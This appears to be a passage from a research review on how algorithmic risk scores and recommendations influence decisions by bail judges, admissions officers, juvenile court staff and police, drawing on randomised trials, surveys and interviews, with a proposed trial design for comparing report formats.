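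In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang study bail judges who receive a prediction and a recommendation to release or detain. At the tool's cut-off, the recommendation and the risk group it implies change together, as they do in Virginia. Their main question, though, is whether judges improve on the tool when they override it. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to address this, and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most overrides were no better than random choices.

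In that court, a format that persuaded judges to follow the tool more often would probably have reduced missed court dates and new arrests without increasing detention. The same test would be less suitable for Virginia, where a judge choosing a sentence must also consider how much punishment the person deserves.

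## Randomised trials of scores in a court and an admissions office

Kentucky and ICE changed their tools for everyone at once, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened without the change. In Dane County, Wisconsin, bail hearings were randomly assigned to have a risk assessment or not. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and court staff gave the judicial officer a PSA printout only if the number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe this as the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases.

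### Bail hearings with and without the printout

The judicial officers, called commissioners, chose mainly between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail, which keeps him in jail until he pays. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) watched some of the hearings for *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. The hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner usually ordered one.

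The printout gave the two six-point scores, the violence flag, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. The commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident with or without the printout. The lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's record, job or family.

The first results cover 1,891 people arrested in the trial's first year. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, treating each recommendation as either "signature bond" or "cash bail". The percentages below come from the counts in an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

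| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner ordered a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond ordered when the tool recommended one | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail ordered when the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |

Commissioners ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, and Imai and colleagues conclude that the printout had little overall effect on decisions. But with the printout, commissioners were somewhat more lenient when the tool recommended leniency and stricter when it recommended cash bail.

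### Why a 70% match isn't 70% influence

Commissioners without the printout couldn't see the recommendation, yet their decisions matched it in 70% of cases. The tool didn't cause those matches. Commissioners and the tool both considered the charge and the defendant's record, and both favored signature bonds. Even if their choices had been unrelated, they would have matched in about 57% of cases:

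0.748 × 0.635 + 0.252 × 0.365 ≈ 0.57,

where 0.748 and 0.635 are the shares of cases in which the commissioners and the tool chose a signature bond.

The better measure of the printout's influence is the increase in matches, which was 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 9.5 points. Under the simple formula for agreement given earlier, commissioners would have followed the tool in

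(0.755 − 0.699) ÷ (1 − 0.699) ≈ 19%

of cases, and most of those decisions would have been the same anyway. The 5.6 points are also a net figure. If the printout led some commissioners to decide against the recommendation, it changed more decisions than that.

A court without a comparison group would have seen only the 76% match. Washington, DC's 83% agreement rate has the same limitation.

The printout probably mattered most in close cases. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The commissioner called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, choosing to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

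### Did the decisions get better?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. One is giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again. The other is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, an outcome nobody can observe directly.

Randomization still lets them measure the change in the second kind of error, because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of those people get signature bonds in one group, correspondingly fewer get unnecessary cash bail.

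In Imai and colleagues' counts, signature bonds with no new arrest made up 52.4% of cases without the printout and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary cash bail fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases. These two kinds of error together fell by just under 2 points, but the margin of error on this simple comparison is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change, using slightly updated data and adjusting for defendants' characteristics.

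Following the recommendation in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed on their own. Agreeing with it more often therefore wouldn't necessarily have improved their decisions, unlike in the court that Angelova and colleagues studied. One weakness of the error measure is that it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest.

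The final results, from all 30 months, show a similar pattern. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found modest but statistically significant shifts toward the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% received signature bonds with the printout, compared with 58% without it. Most of this decrease was offset by an increase in cash bail of $500 or less. New arrests were nearly the same in the two groups (28% with the printout and 27% without), and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

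Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates in Dane County, so the tool may have given commissioners little useful information. Bail may also have had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would get into trouble on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If either explanation is right, a clearer report could change decisions without reducing missed hearings or arrests.

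### What the court trial can't separate

Commissioners received the two scores, the violence flag, the overall recommendation and the criminal history on one printout, so the trial can't show which of them changed decisions. The commissioner in the close case seems to have relied on the recommendation. But a judge who later reviewed bail decisions told Greiner and colleagues that he used the scores and paid little attention to the recommendation. He also largely ignored the flag because he didn't know how the tool calculated it.

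The prosecutor and defense lawyer also had the printout, so some of its effect may have come through them. For example, a prosecutor who read a low score might have agreed to a signature bond.

Another difficulty is that the same commissioners decided cases with and without the printout. A commissioner who had seen many printouts might have learned what kinds of defendants the tool rated as risky and applied that knowledge in cases without one. The comparison would then understate the tool's effect. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment seem to have learned in this way.

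Imai and colleagues found no evidence that earlier cases influenced later ones, though their test may have been too weak to detect such an influence. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomising case by case can bias results when people come to trust a tool more, tire of its alerts or learn when it is right. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with this problem.

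### Two scores for the same college applicant

A trial can also vary the score itself. Deliberately showing officials a worse score than a person deserves would be unethical, but two equally good models often give the same person different scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used such differences in a field experiment at a highly selective American university.

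The university had stopped requiring standardized tests, and its admissions officers faced a growing number of applications. Lee and colleagues built two models that predicted each applicant's chance of admission from grades, essays, activities and other information. They trained the first on one year of past decisions and the second on two. Across random pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant from earlier data, the first model scored the admitted applicant higher 86.9% of the time, and the second 87.8%.

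Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 that showed which tenth of the predictions an applicant fell into. For each of 19,545 applications, they saw the score from one randomly chosen model and weren't told which model it was. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2%), and those scores differed by about two points on average.

Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21, 95% interval about −0.2 to 1.1). The effect did not grow steadily as the models' scores moved further apart. Among applicants whom the second model rated higher, showing its score raised admissions by 3.7 points when the gap was four tenths but lowered them by 4.7 points when it was five tenths.

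Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were largely unaffected by which score officers saw. The result rules out a large effect in percentage points, but it doesn't rule out an increase of 1.1 points. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of that size would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter, which many applicants would care about.

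Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. This is weak evidence that the scores influenced decisions, for the same reason as the 70% match in Dane County. The models predicted the university's own past decisions, so their scores would track new decisions even if no officer looked at them. Lee and colleagues, however, take the rise as a sign that the scores were meaningful inputs to decisions.

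### Why officers may have set the score aside

The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to read first or look at again. The score did not by itself determine admission, and it came with no recommendation. An admissions officer who rejected an applicant with a score of 8 was therefore not going against advice, and did not face the extra pressure in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

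The officers also had information that the models lacked, including recommendation letters and the university's priorities for the incoming class. Experienced officers may have felt that a prediction of their own decisions added little once they had read the file.

Many of the differences between the models' scores were also too far from the threshold to affect admission. The scores differed most often for applicants in the middle of the range, who were unlikely to be admitted. Under the decision rule described earlier, changing a score from 4 to 6 won't affect the outcome if the university rarely admits anyone with either score. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lee and colleagues also found no consistent effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

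The experiment can't show whether the officers ignored the score or used it but treated a gap of one or two tenths as unimportant. It measured only final decisions, so it would have missed any change in the order in which officers read applications. No officer received a recommendation, so the experiment also can't show whether adding one would have made a difference.

### A trial that varies only the presentation

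The Dane County trial varied whether commissioners had a printout, and the admissions experiment varied the value of the score. Neither tested different ways of presenting the same estimate. When Dane County's commissioners received a printout, it was always the same kind, and the admissions officers always saw scores in tenths.

A direct test could use the PSA in several courts and randomly assign four versions of the report:

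| Version | What the report says about a defendant with a 30% risk | Change from the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 30% of people with this score had a new arrest | – |
| Success rate | 70% of people with this score had no new arrest | Rewording |
| Category | Moderate risk | Coarsening |
| Rate and recommendation | 30% had a new arrest; release with monthly reporting | Adding a recommendation |

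Everything else on the page should stay the same, including the criminal history, and the lawyers should receive the same version as the judge. This trial would avoid some of the ethical problems of the admissions experiment because every version would use the same estimate. Defendants could still be harmed if one version led judges to detain more people.

The trial would need more than one main outcome. Showing judges a success rate might make them more lenient with everyone, which would raise the share of defendants released without cash bail. Showing them a recommendation might make them more lenient with some defendants and stricter with others, as in Dane County, and leave that share unchanged. Researchers should calculate the recommendation for every defendant, even when the judge doesn't see it, and record how often decisions match it. They should also track who leaves jail.

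Researchers could ask judges for their own estimate of the risk after they read the report. This would help show whether a recommendation had changed the judges' beliefs or only their incentives. The question could be limited to a random subset of cases, because asking it in every case could itself make judges pay more attention to risk.

Suppose 75% of defendants are released without cash bail under the first version, and the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%. With a stricter standard of significance to allow for three comparisons, each version needs about

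(2.39 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,450 cases.

That assumes courts randomize case by case. But a judge who saw "30%" in one case and "moderate" in the next would soon learn what "moderate" meant. It would be better for each judge to use one version for a block of cases and then switch, with the order and timing of switches chosen at random. Wang and Baiocchi propose a related design for testing whether a tool helps, in which some people start or stop using it at staggered times.

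Randomising blocks of cases instead of individual cases requires a larger trial, because decisions by the same judge tend to be alike. If each block has 200 cases and 1% of the variation in decisions lies between blocks, the trial needs about three times as many cases (1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99).

| Smallest effect to detect | Four versions, randomized by case | Four versions, in blocks of 200 |
|---|---|---|
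| 10 points | 1,300 cases | 3,900 cases |
| 5 points | 5,800 cases | 17,400 cases |
| 3 points | 16,700 cases | 50,000 cases |

Comparing each judge's decisions under different versions could reduce the numbers in the last column, but planning for a 10-point effect would still be optimistic. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. In Dane County the whole printout raised agreement by only 5.6 points, and rewording one line of it would probably have a smaller effect. The county had 1,891 cases in the first year, so even a trial run in blocks to detect a 5-point effect would need a year of cases from about nine counties of that size.

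## Surveys and interviews on what decision-makers prefer and how they use scores

Trials can show whether a score changed officials' decisions, but not what the officials thought of it. Researchers have therefore asked judges, probation staff, clinicians and police officers how they like to receive risk estimates, how much risk they would tolerate and how they use scores at work. The answers are good evidence of opinions but weaker evidence of behavior, because people may not know what influenced them or may not want to say.

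### Preferred formats

The 403 judges in the University of Alabama study rated the probative value of a message about a patient's risk, meaning how much it helped to settle the legal question. Some judges read a prediction, expressed as a probability, a frequency or a category, while others read a description of the risk or advice on managing it. The study built on earlier work with judges by Kwartner, Lyons and Boccaccini (2006).

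Judges' ratings of the reports were a poor guide to their rulings. Among the predictions, they rated those expressed as categories highest, but format did not affect how strictly they ruled. They rated predictions, descriptions and management advice as equally probative, but ruled more strictly after reading a prediction. A court that chose its reports by asking judges which they found most useful would have missed this difference, which affected patients.

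Dolores, in *The impact of differential forms of risk communication on judicial decision-making*, similarly found that judges who read about a person's risk factors and how to manage them were more likely to discharge the person than judges who read a prediction. The two versions differed in content as well as format, since advice on managing a risk tells the judge what might make release safe. Judges' attitudes toward social science and risk assessment also predicted how useful they found the psychologist's opinion. A low rating may therefore reflect doubts about the field, which new wording is unlikely to remove.

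In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026) interviewed 15 British doctors and nurses about the Oxford Suicide Assessment Tool (OxSATS), which estimates the risk of suicide in the 6 and 12 months after a patient self-harms. Eleven preferred percentages to categories, partly because they saw risk as a continuum. With so few participants, even a random sample would be compatible with anywhere from about 45% to 92% of clinicians preferring percentages. The participants had also just tried OxSATS, which gives only percentages, and the researchers asking them about it worked at Oxford.

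The clinicians liked percentages, but more than half thought the tool's estimate was too low for the higher-risk of two hypothetical patients. They also wanted guidance on what percentage should worry them. A category provides that guidance, which may be why the Alabama judges rated categories highly.

Neither group's preference shows which format people understand best. In the experiment by Batastini and colleagues, for example, former jurors who heard only a category greatly overestimated the risk.

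### How much risk justifies commitment

Mossman and Hart (1993), in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, point out that commitment to a hospital is an either-or decision that often rests on ambiguous evidence. Someone therefore has to decide how much risk is enough to commit a person. Monahan and Silver (2003), in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, showed 26 judges five levels of risk from a study of violence among psychiatric patients and asked where they would set the threshold for short-term commitment. As a group, the judges chose the third level, a 26% chance of a violent act. Under the decision rule described earlier, that threshold treats a mistaken release as about 2.8 times as bad as a mistaken commitment.

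The judges did not share a 26% threshold, as their answers varied greatly. If a tool's developers started "high risk" at 26%, the label would match some judges' thresholds and mislead other judges. Monahan and Silver note that the choice of threshold is widely regarded as a matter of policy rather than science, which is a reason not to leave it to the developers. But if each judge sets a private threshold, a patient's liberty depends partly on which judge hears the case. A legislature or a public committee could set a common threshold, as local committees do when they draw up the PSA's grid, though the survey suggests that many judges would disagree with it.

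The 26% figure may also depend on the question's wording and response options, as the experiments by Slovic and Monahan and by Scurich and John suggest. For example, a judge whose threshold fell between two of the five levels had to pick one of them.

A judge's stated threshold may also have little to do with his or her rulings. The New York judge who told ideas42 that he or she had never thought about release in terms of a probability could still have named a percentage in a survey. To find out whether judges apply their stated thresholds, researchers would need to compare those thresholds with rulings in cases where they know the judge's own estimate of the risk.

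### What juvenile court staff read into "high risk"

When a report gives only a category, readers have to supply the number themselves. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, studied how 309 people who work in American juvenile courts do this. About 80% were probation officers and 15% were judges or magistrates. Each read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers randomly varied his race and whether a risk tool had rated him low, moderate, high or very high risk. Participants estimated the chance that he would reoffend in the following year, then did the same for a generic youth at each of the four risk levels.

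| Risk level | Michael: any new crime | Generic youth: any new crime | Generic youth: violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Moderate | 37% | 37% | 25% |
| High | 51% | 61% | 43% |
| Very high | 55% | 73% | 57% |

The average estimate rose with the risk level, as it should, but individual estimates varied widely. Estimates for Michael ran from 0% to 50% when he was rated low risk and from 0% to about 90% when he was rated in the top two levels. Estimates of 0% and 90% can't both be good readings of the same report, but McPhee and colleagues had no actual reoffending rates for these levels, so they couldn't say exactly who was wrong.

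Participants also took "very high" to mean a much greater risk for a generic youth than for Michael. This may be because they rated the generic youth at all four levels, which would encourage them to spread their answers out. Michael's short record may also have lowered their estimates of his risk.

Participants then read that Michael had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, and said how likely they were to revoke his probation and place him in a residential facility. Most thought it unlikely. His risk level had no significant direct relationship with their answers, but people who gave a higher estimate of his risk were more willing to place him. Each step up in risk level raised the estimate by about 18.5 percentage points, and each point of estimated risk went with 0.19 points more willingness to place him:

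18.5 × 0.19 ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

McPhee and colleagues conclude that court staff acted on their own interpretations of the category. That is plausible, but the study randomized only the risk level, so someone who took a harsh view of Michael for other reasons might have both given a high estimate and made a harsh decision.

McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 participants who failed questions about basic facts of the case, including 123 who failed the question about Michael's risk level. Some participants were also wrong about the risk reports used in their own area. Thirty-three said these reports gave a percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states whose tools don't provide one. Researchers should therefore check the actual reports before drawing conclusions from a survey.

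### A message that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool that scores people from 0 to 18 on facts such as age and past convictions, then sorts them into low, typical and high risk. Judges see neither the score nor the category. Their form reads "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high and "NA" if it is typical. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a report on the person's background, which might help the judge identify candidates for alternative sentences.

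An earlier design showed judges the score and where it fell in the range of all scores. The state's sentencing commission removed both after years of criticism from the public and people who work in the courts. The remaining message loses an unusual amount of detail by using the same words for people at opposite ends of the scale.

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges about the tool. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could recall it ever affecting a decision to order a background report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". Several asked Pruss to show them where the message appeared on the form, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they didn't believe the tool was in use in their county.

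Better presentation might have solved part of this problem, since one judge would have preferred the words "high, moderate, or low" and another wanted to see the math. But the judges had settled habits about when to order background reports, and nearly half didn't find the reports helpful. In some counties a report takes 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant could keep that person in jail longer. Most of the judges also said that the general risk of reoffending wasn't central to their sentences. This fits the Pennsylvania sentencing records described earlier.

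Distrust of algorithms only partly explains why the judges disliked this tool. About half worried that it ignored a defendant's humanity, and some feared racial bias. But a small majority supported using risk tools at some stage of a case, and even enthusiasts disliked this one. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk tools preferred a more detailed one that the judge's county already used.

The judges' accounts to Pruss match the court data, in which the commission found no change in how often judges ordered background reports after the tool was introduced. The court data are a valuable check because only 17% of the judges she approached took part. Those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, so their neglect of this one is stronger evidence that judges in general neglected it.

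### Why judges use scores in some cases and not others

In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), bail judges said they used scores selectively. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Participants most often said a hearing lasted about five minutes. One judge described arriving unprepared, opening the file and going straight to the number because there was no time to read the rest. Another found a score useful only when it was very high or very low. Many judges relied on scores in this way even though they doubted the scores' accuracy.

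Judges set a score aside when they thought the tool had counted the wrong things. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score came from a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score because his gun had a high-capacity magazine, which the tool didn't count. In this instance, her behavior matched what she had said in the interview. Rewording the scores would not have answered either objection, because changing "10%" to "10 in 100" doesn't change what the tool counts.

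Some judges used scores to defend their decisions in public. Judge Hall admitted citing a score to justify release when a victim wanted the defendant locked up. When a score didn't help, judges would say they were deciding "despite" it and give their own view of the case. They feared news coverage of a release that went wrong. Albright considers this kind of blame in Kentucky. If a judge decides first and then looks to the score for support, the score's format may change how the judge explains the decision in court without changing the decision.

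Esthappan concludes that using risk scores selectively helped judges justify punitive decisions. The interviews are good evidence that judges used scores selectively, but weaker evidence that this made their decisions harsher. Judge Hall's example involves leniency, and the study didn't measure how scores affected who went to jail.

Judges' honest answers can also exaggerate a tool's influence, because a decision can match a recommendation without being influenced by it. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), in which 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a tool's recommendations. In Dane County, commissioners' decisions were often consistent with the recommendation even in cases where they never saw it. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, overrode their tool's recommendations about half the time.

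### Accountability, bad data and missing services

English police officers found a risk score harder to ignore. In *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven members of one force that had used automated scores since 2016. The software multiplies an offender's estimated risk of reoffending by a measure of harm. This measure adds up points for every offence in the person's criminal career, with 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary. The result ranks people for police attention but isn't a probability.

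Officers used the scores in meetings about where to send staff, and anyone who wanted to disregard a high score had to justify it. A chief inspector feared that someone would be "held to account" if nobody acted on a high score and the person went on to cause harm. Pruss, by contrast, found no sign that managers used Pennsylvania's tool to monitor judges. This difference could explain why the officers considered the scores and the judges didn't, whatever the format. But Marciniak spoke to keen early users, and he found some of them by looking for heavy use in the software logs. Their colleagues may have given the scores less attention, and the logs don't record whether a score changed what anyone did.

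Even these enthusiasts didn't accept every score. One woman appeared on a "most wanted" list because police had arrested her and more than 20 others in a murder inquiry, though they never charged her. The chief inspector checked the records and took her off the list. An offender manager explained that a single tick box separates a suspect from a witness. A clearer format would not have exposed the mistake, which officers found because they had access to the case files.

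Trust also depends on who prepares an assessment. Esthappan found more skepticism about the scores in the court where judges barely knew the pretrial officers. Palo Alto University's *Judicial Preferences Regarding Expert Evidence in Violence Risk Assessment* describes a study of Canadian legal decisions in which judges expressed preferences about experts' qualifications and procedures as well as their findings. Replacing a category with a percentage doesn't address concerns about qualifications or procedures.

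Workload can make people rely on a score, as it did for the hurried bail judges, but it can also stop them from acting on one. The English chief inspector said working with an offender takes three to six months, while new names reach the top of the list within a week or two. The inspector had too few staff to follow them all, so tried to manage "maybe the top one or two" and chose between them on instinct.

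Decision-makers also need services to which they can refer people. One judge in Esthappan's study said her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere for homeless people to go, so she imposed restrictive conditions more often than she wanted. Marciniak describes similar shortages in England, where officers could refer offenders for help with housing or addiction, but cuts had weakened those services. The officers also sought court orders that banned people from parts of town, and people who broke them could be sent to prison.

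Because of these shortages, the finding that judges are more lenient after reading about how to manage a risk may not hold in every court. A judge reading a written case can assume that the recommended treatment exists, but in a county without a clinic, the same advice might give her no practical reason to release anyone.
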